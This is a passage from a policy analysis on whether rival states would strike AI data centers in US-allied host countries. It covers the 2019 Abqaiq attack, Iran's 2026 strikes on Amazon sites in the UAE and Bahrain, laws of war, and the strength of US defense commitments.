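| Bases housing American troops in Iraq, January 2020 | 0 | None |

This pattern comes from only four events in seven months, under one president and with one opponent. American deaths don't always bring retaliation. A truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia in 1996, and the United States never struck Iran for it, although American prosecutors later alleged Iranian involvement. Retaliation didn't require deaths either, since Trump came within minutes of bombing Iran over the drone alone. Still, it seems that deaths made an American strike much more likely, and that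 a rival planning an attack in 2019 would have been wise to avoid causing them.

The Patriot batteries that the United States deployed in October could shoot down some missiles, but their crews also made it harder to attack Saudi Arabia again without killing Americans. Strategists call a force that protects a country in this second way a tripwire.

### A failure of deterrence, or sensible restraint?

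Critics thought the mild response would invite more attacks. Analysts quoted by Fortune warned that Iran and its proxies might conclude from inaction that they could strike with impunity. Nasser said that such attacks would continue without an international response, according to Arab News' *Aramco to reach maximum production capacity by November* (2019). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Reuters that Iranian hard-liners had come to see Trump as a "Twitter tiger" who would do little to punish them. One of the Iranian commanders had reportedly ended a planning meeting by telling the others to start on the next attack.

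One argument for restraint is that the United States had promised Saudi Arabia very little. The two countries had no defense treaty. The closest thing to a commitment was the Carter Doctrine of 1980, which pledged to use force if necessary against any outside power that tried to take control of the Persian Gulf, and the raid on two oil plants was not such an attempt. War with Iran would also have put those plants, and many more like them, at risk of further attacks. PBS reported that the Saudi government initially did not directly blame Iran, and there was little demand in Congress to fight for a kingdom whose agents had murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi a year before.

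Calling the attack a "failure of deterrence" is slightly misleading. The clearest American threat that summer concerned American lives, and Iran seems to have respected it, if the account of Khamenei's conditions is right. The hope that this threat would also protect Saudi property proved wrong. The disadvantage of a precise threshold is that it shows the opponent what it can probably do without being punished.

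Between 2019 and the 2026 war, no attack took anywhere near as much Saudi oil off the market. This doesn't settle the argument, because the deployments might have worked or Iran might have already made its point. The Gulf states were also making themselves less of a target.

### How the Gulf states changed course

After the attack, Saudi Arabia negotiated first with the Houthis in Yemen and later with Iran. The Houthis offered a ceasefire within a week or so, and by early 2020 both sides had publicly acknowledged talks and long-range Houthi strikes on the kingdom had abated, according to the UN panel's report in The Iran Primer. The lull in strikes didn't last. Saudi officials began direct talks with Iran in Baghdad in 2021, and the two countries agreed in Beijing in March 2023 to restore diplomatic relations.

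The UAE had begun changing its policy before the Abqaiq attack, so the attack can't have caused the change, though it probably strengthened the case for it. In July 2019, after attacks on tankers near its coast, the UAE was already withdrawing most of its troops from Yemen, and it sent coast guard officials to Tehran for talks. It returned its ambassador to Iran in 2022, a few months after a Houthi attack on Abu Dhabi killed three people.

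The political gain from frightening a host country may not last. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by January 2026 the Saudi defense minister was warning American officials about the downsides of *not* attacking Iran, even though the Saudis still feared for their oil plants. Iran retaliated against Saudi Arabia after the United States attacked Iran in February, so years of diplomacy had not kept the kingdom safe.

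### What carries over to an AI campus

An AI campus would probably take longer to repair than the Saudi oil plants. Aramco could restore its output within weeks because it had redundant equipment and stored oil. An AI campus has no stored computation to draw on, and after a fire in the server halls, its owner would have to wait for new chips along with other buyers. Users might still see only a short outage if the operator could move their inference elsewhere.

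Destroying an AI data center campus would affect world prices less than the attack on Abqaiq did. Oil trades on a world market, so the fire at Abqaiq raised costs for importers everywhere and gave many governments a reason to care. Losing a campus would mostly hurt one or two developers and their customers. But Trump could play down the Saudi loss because the United States produced so much oil of its own. A president could not play down the loss of a campus as easily if a leading American developer had been doing its main research there.

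The biggest difference from the Saudi case is American ownership. Aramco belonged to the Saudi state, so it was easy to treat the strike as another country's problem. That would be much harder if the target were a building owned by Amazon. Stargate UAE, an Emirati project for an American developer, falls somewhere in between. But American ownership wouldn't guarantee retaliation. The drone that Iran shot down in June 2019 belonged to the US military, and Trump still decided that it wasn't worth killing 150 Iranians. A strike on a data center might also kill no Americans, especially at night, because few people work on site.

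## What happened when Iran struck American data centers in the Gulf in 2026?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American forces. The next morning, some of the drones hit Amazon data centers. No state had used physical force against a public cloud before, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI.

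### The strikes and threats, March to July

The first attack came before sunrise on Sunday, 1 March. According to RUSI, drones hit two Amazon buildings in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), is almost the same but attributes the Bahrain damage to a drone that landed near the site. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts all three buildings as struck, but Amazon is the better authority on its own buildings. The Intercept, an American news site, puts the strikes three days into the war, but Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* also dates them to the Sunday, one day after Khamenei's death.

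On 11 March, a missile destroyed a building in Tehran belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. The same day, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of 29 "legitimate" technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Tasnim is close to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. The list included six targets for IBM, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, according to Emily Harding's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of the targets were offices rather than data centers.

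Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again on 1 April. *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the site. Also in April, Iran's armed forces released a video presenting Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that it showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight".

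The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in June, but the ceasefire never held firmly. In late June they agreed to halt a new round of tit-for-tat attacks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. American forces attacked Iran for two days that week while an American official insisted that Washington was still committed to negotiating, according to an Al Jazeera story carried in Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran war* (2026).

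Two weeks later, the IRGC announced that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* dates the announcement to Monday, 20 July, while Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) dates it to Tuesday. An overnight attack would explain the difference. Iran said the strike was a response to an American attack on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in southwestern Iran. Kashevarova's report for Russian state television, *КСИР в ответ на атаки США ударил по центру данных Amazon* (2026), dates that attack to the night of 18–19 July.

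Bahrain said that it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not say what they had targeted or damaged. Amazon's status page did not confirm the strike, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports the strike as fact and cites satellite images of extensive damage, but does not specify which attack caused it. It also dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April. This is probably a mistake, because the ceasefire was in force that day and Amazon's notices date the disruption from March.

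| Date (2026) | Data center | Attacker | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Iran | Amazon confirmed direct hits |
| 1 March | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iran | Amazon confirmed damage from a drone that landed nearby |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Israel, the United States or both | Iran confirmed the strike and blamed both |
| 1 April | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iran | Bahrain confirmed a fire |
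| 21 July | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iran | Iran claimed it, and CNN reported it as fact |

CNN counts at least five data centers attacked by early August, including one in Iran. The rest would be two in the UAE and two in Bahrain, which fits later reports that more than one of Amazon's Bahrain sites was damaged.

The war was still going on in December. In November, Trump said further American attacks were "highly unlikely" if talks with Iran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). By 7 December the talks had stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports (ABC News, 2026, *Iran live updates*).

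### Did the United States retaliate for the data centers?

CNN wrote that the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's" data centers, but did not name the site or quote an official in that sentence. The most likely site is the Bank Sepah building, which a missile hit early on 11 March, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026).

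Published accounts disagree about who carried out the strike on the Iranian bank. A Shafaq News headline, *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* (2026), attributes it to Israel, Geopolitical Monitor attributes it to both the United States and Israel, and Harding does not name an attacker. Israel confirmed that dozens of its jets had bombed internal security sites in Tehran that day, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), so Israel is at least as plausible an attacker as the United States. Accounts also differ on what was hit, which Iran's foreign minister called a bank branch full of employees and The Jerusalem Post described as a data center that was processing salaries for the Iranian military.

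Even if the missile was American, the strike may have had nothing to do with Amazon. A bank that pays Iran's soldiers is an attractive target in its own right, and this one had suffered an apparent cyberattack the day before. The blog Hot Air (2026) raises the possibility that the strike answered Iranian threats against banks in neighboring countries, but the threats probably came after the strike. CGTN's *Iran says it will target US-Israeli economic, banking interests in region* (2026) reports that Iran made them after the missile hit the bank. IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) reports that Iran's military command claimed the attack had given it a "free hand" against economic targets. Iran's threats may therefore have been a response to an attack on a data center.

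There is no good evidence that Washington announced any strike as a reply to the attacks on Amazon. It is harder to establish what Washington said about the data centers. After the Bank Sepah strike, Harding was still calling for "a clear policy" of treating attacks on critical American companies' assets as attacks on the United States, which suggests that no such policy existed then. Officials may still have warned Iran privately or in narrower terms.

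### What Amazon and its customers lost

The March strikes disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, according to Kahn. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from putting out fires.

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. A region normally has several "availability zones", each with its own data centers and power supply, so a customer with copies in two zones can keep running if one fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. Amazon advised customers to move to regions outside the war zone.

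In March, Harding called the damage moderate, but it turned out to be lasting. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE would not restart (AFP, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). Both reports attribute the losses to the drone strikes in March. That is probably right for the UAE, but later attacks may have done much of the damage in Bahrain.

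Amazon planned to stay in both countries. It was replacing the equipment and promised an update on restoring service "in the coming months". Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. The permanent losses fell on customers who had no backup elsewhere and could no longer copy their data. Recovery was slower than at Aramco, which restored its oil capacity within weeks in 2019, while Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline after six months.

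### Insurance, OpenAI's lease and the Emirati redesign

CNN reports that insurance costs for data centers are rising sharply and that some owners may not be able to get cover at all. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were hesitating to go ahead with projects. CNN gives no prices, so it is hard to tell how many investments the increase would stop. Harding suggests that the American government could act as a backup insurer if ordinary policies don't pay out for acts of war.

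OpenAI, the most important user of Stargate UAE, also had not yet committed to the project. When the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, officials said OpenAI would be its first tenant and eventually take 20% of the capacity. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress". The unsigned lease doesn't prove that the war deterred OpenAI, since negotiations over a project this large could stall for many reasons.

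The Emirati government is responding by making the sites harder to destroy. Besides splitting up the campus, officials are considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains, according to The Straits Times. The redesign includes air defenses and will probably also include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt is going ahead with some added protection. Reuters could not find out how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and schedules.

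Dispersal would limit what an attacker could destroy in one strike, but would give the UAE more places to defend. Tunnels take time to build, and even a short delay would use up the UAE's two-month lead over the United States in getting chips running.

Air defenses will help, but they can't guarantee that any one data center will escape damage. By 10 March, the UAE had intercepted 241 of the 262 ballistic missiles fired at it, and only two had landed on its territory, according to the Institute for the Study of War. But drones still did lasting damage to Amazon's buildings.

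### Why did Iran choose data centers?

RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose, because the buildings are large and Iran had been striking other Gulf targets fairly accurately. It suggests several motives, which could all have applied at once.

One possible reason for the strikes is to inflict economic harm. The Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and attacks damage their reputation as safe places to invest. A strike on a data center used by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, might have done similar harm, but hitting an American company also puts pressure on Trump, because big technology firms drive the growth of the American stock market.

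Iran may also have hoped to disrupt American or Israeli military computing, or to learn from the effects whether the data centers were doing any. RUSI doubts that this was a major motive, because Iran almost certainly didn't know what was running there. The last motive is to disrupt daily life, because people who can't pay for things or reach their bank feel that the war affects them directly.

The economic motive fits the rest of the campaign best. Iran was also attacking refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and CNN describes the strategy as an attempt to counter military strength with economic pain. Data centers suited this strategy because they were visibly American. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley public policy professor, told CNN that an Amazon site "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". The Gulf states have pledged over $2 trillion in AI-related investments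 with the United States, on condition that they drop the equivalent Chinese technology. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) places some of the blame on Washington, because the US government made the data centers a test of loyalty and then put them to military use.

None of these motives requires Iran to fear American dominance in AI. Losing Amazon's general cloud regions was unlikely to slow any frontier developer much. The video about Stargate UAE comes closer to suggesting such a fear, since that campus is meant for OpenAI. But the campus was a construction site in April, and an attack would mainly have hurt the UAE's ambitions.

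### Were the data centers lawful targets?

Iran justified the attacks by saying that Amazon works for the American military. Amazon does share the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the military uses Amazon's cloud to run Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence work, according to Kahn. It is unknown whether the data centers in the UAE and Bahrain did any military work.

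International humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, presumes that a building is civilian. An attacker may strike it only if it is contributing effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that whether a data center qualifies depends on what that facility is doing at the time. On the dominant view, an entire data center that meets this test can become a military objective, even if it also hosts civilian services. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, considers any data center that supports the Pentagon's cloud contract a lawful target.

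An attack on a military objective can still be illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. RUSI counts outages, lost data and damage to other critical services as civilian harm, and thinks that military use of the Amazon sites would not necessarily have justified that harm. The legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write, in an article quoted by The Intercept, that an attacker must also limit the strike to the part of a data center that holds military servers, if it can.

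Iran's explanation doesn't fit these rules well. Its Fars news agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker is supposed to have good reason to believe that a site plays such a role before attacking it. The Intercept reported that Iranian state television said the aim was to highlight the role, which implies that Iran already knew about it. In July, Iran cited the attack on Darkhovin as well as Amazon's military work, but a wish to retaliate doesn't make a building a military objective.

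Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that even cloud providers may not know what a given data center supports. Keeping military data in separate buildings, as the UAE is considering, would give the other sites a stronger legal claim to protection. But Harding expects that states such as Iran and Russia would ignore the legal distinction, so those sites might still be attacked.

The law gives a rival no particular reason to attack an ally's data center instead of an American one. Microsoft runs cloud regions inside the United States that only the Pentagon may use, and those are much clearer military objectives than anything Amazon is known to have had in the UAE. The Intercept also asked Kalpouzos about the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic. Kalpouzos said a site could become targetable while it was training a model for use in military operations. The same reasoning would apply to a campus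 in Abu Dhabi.

### How well does the case fit the weak-link claim?

The attacks showed that a state at war with the United States might hit American companies' data centers in other countries. They are much weaker evidence that a rival that could strike either the host country or the United States would choose the host country, because Iran could not easily reach the American mainland.

Iran was also already suffering the retaliation that a rival would normally fear. By 11 March, American forces had struck 5,500 targets in Iran, according to the American commander quoted by the Institute for the Study of War. In the model of the attacker's choice, an isolated strike on an allied site brought the attacker an expected harm of 15. During a war, only the additional retaliation counts. Suppose Iran already saw a 90% chance of heavy bombing, which would do it 200 units of harm, and hitting Amazon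 would raise that chance to 92%. The strike would then add only 4 to Iran's expected harm, so a target worth 5 to Iran would be worth attacking during the war but not in peacetime.

Another difficulty is that Iran attacked data centers in addition to American forces, rather than as a safer substitute for them. In the days around the July strike on Amazon, the IRGC claimed to have hit American military facilities in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to The Jerusalem Post. A state that chose data centers because it expected a milder response would have left the bases alone, as Iran reportedly did in 2019 when it chose to strike Saudi oil plants instead.

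The timing of the strikes weakly supports the same conclusion. The well-dated strikes on Amazon all came during open fighting and none during the ceasefire, even though the two countries were attacking each other again in June. If Iran had believed that the United States would let attacks on data centers go unpunished, the ceasefire would have been a good time for salami tactics. But Iran had plenty of other reasons for restraint in those months.

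Russia and China may still draw lessons from the war, and RUSI expects other states to follow Iran's example. Their planners have seen that a few drones can disable a cloud region for months, and that the United States did not clearly treat the attacks on Amazon as a reason to use more force. Some may conclude that the United States is unlikely to retaliate for attacks on data centers. That would be a risky inference, because the United States was already bombing Iran and never had to decide whether to start a war over a data center.

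## Does a defense treaty raise the cost of striking a host's data centers?

A defense treaty with the United States probably makes it more dangerous for a rival to strike a host's data centers. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe have such treaties. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain had one when Iran hit the Amazon buildings there. The wording of the treaties adds less to the danger than one might expect, because none of them mentions data centers or commits the United States to a particular response.

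### What the agreements promise

| Agreement | Trigger | What the United States must do | Senate approval | Does it cover a private data center? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Atlantic Treaty, Articles 5 and 6 (1949) | Armed attack on a member's territory in Europe or North America, or on its forces, ships or aircraft in the area | Assist the victim with "such action as it deems necessary" | Yes | Yes, on a member's territory in the treaty area |
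| US–Japan treaty, Article V (1960) | Armed attack on either country in territory that Japan administers | Act "to meet the common danger", following its constitutional processes | Yes | Yes, in Japan |
| US–South Korea treaty (1953) | Armed attack on either country's territory in the Pacific area | Nearly the same as for Japan | Yes | Yes, in South Korea |
| Executive order on Qatar (2025) | Armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | Take "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary | No | Yes, in Qatar |
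| Bahrain agreement (2023) | External aggression, or the threat of it | Meet at once and decide on a response | No | Probably, in Bahrain |
| US–Saudi Strategic Defense Agreement (2025) | None published | No published duty to defend | No | Unknown |
| UAE's status as a "major defense partner" (2024) | None | No duty to defend | No | No |

Whether a defense treaty covers a data center depends on the building's location. NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* defines an attack on a member as one on its territory, or on its forces, vessels or aircraft in the treaty area. A data center in Frankfurt is on German territory, so the treaty covers it whoever owns it. But read literally, the treaty doesn't cover Hawaii, which is in neither North America nor the North Atlantic, so the allies would have no duty to respond to a strike on a data center in Honolulu.

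The US–Japan *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) covers all territory under Japanese administration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senkakus (Diaoyu/Diaoyutai) Dispute*, Donald Trump in 2017 and Joe Biden in 2021 both affirmed that this includes the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that China also claims. If the treaty covers those islands, it would be hard to argue that it excludes a data center near Tokyo. The US–South Korea treaty has very similar wording. When the Senate approved it by 81 votes to 6, Time magazine noted that it didn't oblige the United States to keep any troops in the country.

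The Gulf promises are newer and weaker. Qatar has the most explicit one, an executive order titled *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, which Trump signed on 29 September 2025 after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha. It is the only text in the table that names critical infrastructure, though it doesn't define the term. The phrase adds little for a data center hit by a missile, because the order already covers attacks on Qatari territory. It might matter for a cyberattack, or for offshore gas platforms and cables. It also suggests that Washington could treat property damage as serious even if nobody died, which was the weak point in its protection of Saudi Arabia in 2019.

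CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the order's guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but notes that the next president could easily reverse it. A data center that opened in Qatar in 2028 might lose this protection in January 2029. The order also creates no right that Qatar could enforce in court. A president can leave a treaty too, but the treaty with Japan requires a year's notice, and Congress passed a law in 2023 that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally.

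Britain joined Bahrain's *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* in 2025 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026). If anyone attacks or threatens Bahrain, the parties must "immediately meet at the most senior levels" and carry out whatever response they decide on. Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute told the UK Parliament that the agreement is binding in international law. Dent also reports that it is nicknamed "Article 4.5", placing it between NATO's duty to consult (Article 4) and its duty to assist (Article 5).

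Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have the largest AI plans in the Gulf, have the weakest written defense commitments from the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Saudi agreement lists arms sales, Saudi payments toward American costs and easier access for American defense firms, but no promise to defend the kingdom. The governments did not disclose the full terms (Hartung, 2025), so there could be a private assurance. The UAE's status as a major defense partner allows joint training and exercises, according to Borter and Shalal's *Biden designates UAE as a second major defense partner after India*. The UAE also has a defense cooperation agreement, but the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) states that it is not a mutual defense treaty. Stargate UAE is therefore being built in a country that the United States has no written duty to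 defend.

### Why even Article 5 leaves the response open

CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression* says the United States worded Article 5 carefully so that no aggressive European action could drag it into a war. Each member decides for itself what action is "necessary", and armed force is only one option. The Japanese and Korean treaties refer to constitutional processes, which leaves room for Congress to have a say before the United States goes to war.

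NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. All the allies agreed that it applied, and their first joint measures included sending radar planes to patrol American skies and ships to the eastern Mediterranean. Each government then decided for itself whether to fight in Afghanistan. Allies would have more discretion over how to respond to a burned server hall than they had after attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people.

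Lawyers could also dispute whether a strike on one building was an "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that only the gravest uses of force qualify. The United States has long rejected that distinction. A missile strike on a large data center would probably qualify under either view, but sabotage by an unidentified person might not. The court also held that a state may use force in another's defense only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help. The Japanese government could therefore contain the incident by treating a strike as a crime or an accident.

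The treaties mainly affect whether the United States responds to a strike, and hardly affect how harshly. In the model of the attacker's choice, the attacker gained 5 from striking an allied site, and a treaty that made retaliation likely enough would turn that gain into a loss. But if the treaty made some response certain, and the response was a round of sanctions that did the attacker 15 units of harm, the attacker would still gain 20 − 15 = 5, since it values the damage from the strike at 20.

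A defense treaty makes it more awkward for the United States to do nothing after an attack on the host. A president who did not respond to a missile strike on Japan would give South Korea, Poland and every other ally a reason to doubt the American promise to defend them. Trump had much less reason to worry about this in 2019, when he could truthfully say that he had made the Saudis no such promise. American troops stationed in the host country as a tripwire may add more to deterrence than the treaty's text does.

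### Does it matter if an American company owns the building?

American ownership of a data center matters politically, but it doesn't by itself make a strike on the data center an attack on the United States. A state can defend itself when another state attacks its territory or armed forces, and perhaps its embassies or ships. An American merchant ship keeps its American legal nationality in foreign waters, but buildings have no equivalent status. An Amazon data center in Bahrain is on Bahraini territory and subject to Bahraini law.

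A company's nationality gives its government only the right to claim compensation on its behalf, and even that right can be uncertain. In a 1970 case about a Canadian company with Belgian shareholders, the International Court of Justice ruled that the claim normally belongs to the state where the company is incorporated, not the state its shareholders come from. If Amazon held a building through a subsidiary incorporated in the host country, the claim would normally belong to the host country rather than the United States.

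The Justice Department has long argued that the Constitution lets presidents use limited force abroad without Congress's approval to protect American lives and property. American ownership of a data center therefore gives a president a legal argument for retaliating if it is attacked, but no duty to do so. The president would still have to justify the retaliation under international law, which would be easiest if the host asked for help.

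The US defense treaty with Japan would cover a data center there even if its owner were Japanese, and American ownership would mostly add public anger. The UAE has no such treaty, so deterring a strike there would depend mostly on that anger. Stargate UAE is probably Emirati property and may lack even the protection of American ownership, although the loss of chips that OpenAI depended on might cause nearly as much outrage.

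### Do defense pacts prevent attacks?

For *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), the political scientist Paul Huth studied 58 confrontations between 1885 and 1984 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. Deterrence succeeded in 34 of them. It was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick battlefield victory, and when the defender matched the attacker's moves instead of giving way or bullying. It was less likely to succeed when the defender had backed down in an earlier confrontation with the same opponent. A formal alliance with the target did not reliably improve the odds.

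This last result may come from the choice of cases rather than from a weakness in treaties. Huth looked only at crises, and an attacker that takes an alliance seriously would not start one. James Fearon, another political scientist, made this argument about Huth's cases in 1994.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 rivals would each like to attack a state that has no treaty. Fifty of them threaten it, and 25 go on to attack, so deterrence succeeds in half of the crises. If the state has a treaty, only the ten most determined rivals threaten it, and six of them attack. The treaty has cut attacks from 25 to six, but deterrence now succeeds in only 40% of the crises, so a researcher who looked only at crises might conclude that the treaty did harm.

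Huth's study is also better evidence about wars than about raids. He counted a minor clash as a success for deterrence if the attacker didn't get its way, so his failures might not include a strike that wrecked a data center and killed nobody. And the ability to prevent a quick battlefield victory matters much less when the attack involves a few drones and lasts minutes.

*Defense Pacts* (2011), by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, avoids the problem of looking only at crises by comparing pairs of states year by year from 1816 to 2001. States with allies pledged to defend them were less likely to become the target of a militarized dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war. Johnson and Leeds also found no sign that having such allies made states more aggressive, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that a stronger promise to the UAE would embolden it.

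States don't enter defense treaties at random, and this can bias a comparison of states with and without them in either direction. If the United States mostly signs treaties with states it would have defended anyway, the treaties will seem to deter attacks that its interest in those states would have deterred without them. If states mostly seek treaties when they feel threatened, the treaties will look useless or even dangerous, because those states were already more likely to be attacked.

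Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers tried to avoid this problem in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015) by comparing the same states before and after they formed defensive alliances. They found little sign that new alliances reduced disputes, and in the period before nuclear weapons, conflict tended to increase after states formed one. Leeds and Johnson replied in 2017 that this design didn't suit the question and that the evidence still favored deterrence. A before-and-after comparison controls for lasting differences between states, such as geography, but not for the danger that usually leads states to sign defense pacts.

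On balance, this evidence favors a modest deterrent effect, though its size is very uncertain. Nobody in this debate has measured how well treaties protect a single commercial building.

Research on whether allies honor their commitments has the same selection problem. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell estimated in 2000 that states honored their alliance commitments about three-quarters of the time when war tested them between 1816 and 1944. A later count by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) found 66% before 1945 but only 22% between 1945 and 2003. Attackers choose which commitments to test and have mostly avoided the strongest, so the record since 1945 largely covers weak ones. The 22% figure is therefore the wrong value to use in the model for the chance that the United States would defend Japan.

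A credible defense treaty with Japan might protect data centers there partly by making those in the UAE more attractive targets for a rival.

### The Gulf promises in 2026

Iran had already fired on Qatar in a limited attack in June 2025, after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Trump's order followed three months later. Within another five months, Iran attacked Qatar again, along with the other five members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. It fired more than 6,700 drones and missiles at the six countries between 28 February and 17 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026).

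One of the targets was Ras Laffan, Qatar's main liquefied natural gas export complex. The March attack there cut the country's export capacity by an estimated 17%, or about 3% of world supply, and the state energy company expects the loss to last for years. This was clearly an armed attack on Qatar's critical infrastructure. Iran launched drones toward another site in Qatar on 9 July, just after the ceasefire collapsed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatar Tells Iran All Parties Should Commit to Diplomacy* (2026).

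The order didn't keep Qatar safe, but American forces were already bombing Iran, so this was a poor test of what the order might do in peacetime. It is also nearly impossible to tell whether any given American strike on Iran was a response to the attack on Ras Laffan. Different wording could not easily have solved a further problem, which is that the order promised to protect Qatar from outside attackers, but Iran attacked Qatar because the United States had gone to war.

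Bahrain held the talks its defense agreement calls for. On 5 March, four days after an Iranian drone damaged the Amazon site there, Bahrain's national security adviser held "extraordinary consultations" under Article II with the American commander for the region and the head of Britain's armed forces, according to the adviser's website, nasser.bh (2026). Bahrain may have gained something practical from the talks, but they did not stop the strikes, and Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again on 1 April.

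The UAE, which had no written promise, received nearly half of Iran's attacks on the Gulf states. It also had closer ties to Israel and more commercial targets than Qatar, so its share of the attacks doesn't show that Qatar's order diverted any of them. Iran attacked the UAE even during the ceasefire. On 17 May, a drone hit a generator at the Barakah nuclear power plant, outside its inner perimeter. This strike is a better test than Ras Laffan because Iran risked ending the lull in the bombing.

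Yet the United States did a lot to defend the UAE without being obliged to. American and Gulf air defenses worked together, and in March and May the administration used emergency powers to speed up more than $30 billion in arms sales to the UAE, Qatar and three other countries. The UAE itself also reportedly bombed Iranian energy sites. A rival that read only the treaties would have underestimated the resistance it would meet, although the prospect of that resistance didn't deter Iran either.

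The host governments have noticed the limits of American protection. Al-Monitor's *Rubio says U.S. won't do anything that would undermine Gulf security* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised in June to be "completely aligned with our partners in the Gulf". By September, Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman was saying that Gulf states could not rely solely on the United States, according to CNA's *Qatar says Gulf cannot rely on US alone for security* (2026). Euronews' *Qatar and UAE say Gulf cannot rely on US alone* (2026) reports that the UAE took the same view. In October, Qatar proposed a non-aggression agreement between the Gulf states and Iran while preparing new defense partnerships of its own, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatar Calls for Non-Aggression Pact with Iran* (2026). The proposal came just over a year after Trump's guarantee, and Iran had already attacked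 Qatar.

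## Would China strike data centers in Japan during a war over Taiwan?

China would probably not open a war over Taiwan by striking data centers in Japan. That would risk bringing Japan into the war without damaging its airfields, which matter far more to the fighting. Once China had struck the airfields, hitting a data center would add little to that risk, but it would use up missiles that China could aim at military targets.

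Unlike Iran, China can choose between targets in allied countries and targets in the United States. *Concrete Sky*, a Hudson Institute study by Walton and Shugart, says that Chinese forces can attack airfields anywhere in the world, including in the continental United States. Japan is also a very different host from the UAE. It has a defense treaty with the United States, and in 2022 it hosted about 55,000 American military personnel, more than any other foreign country.

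### Doctrine and inference

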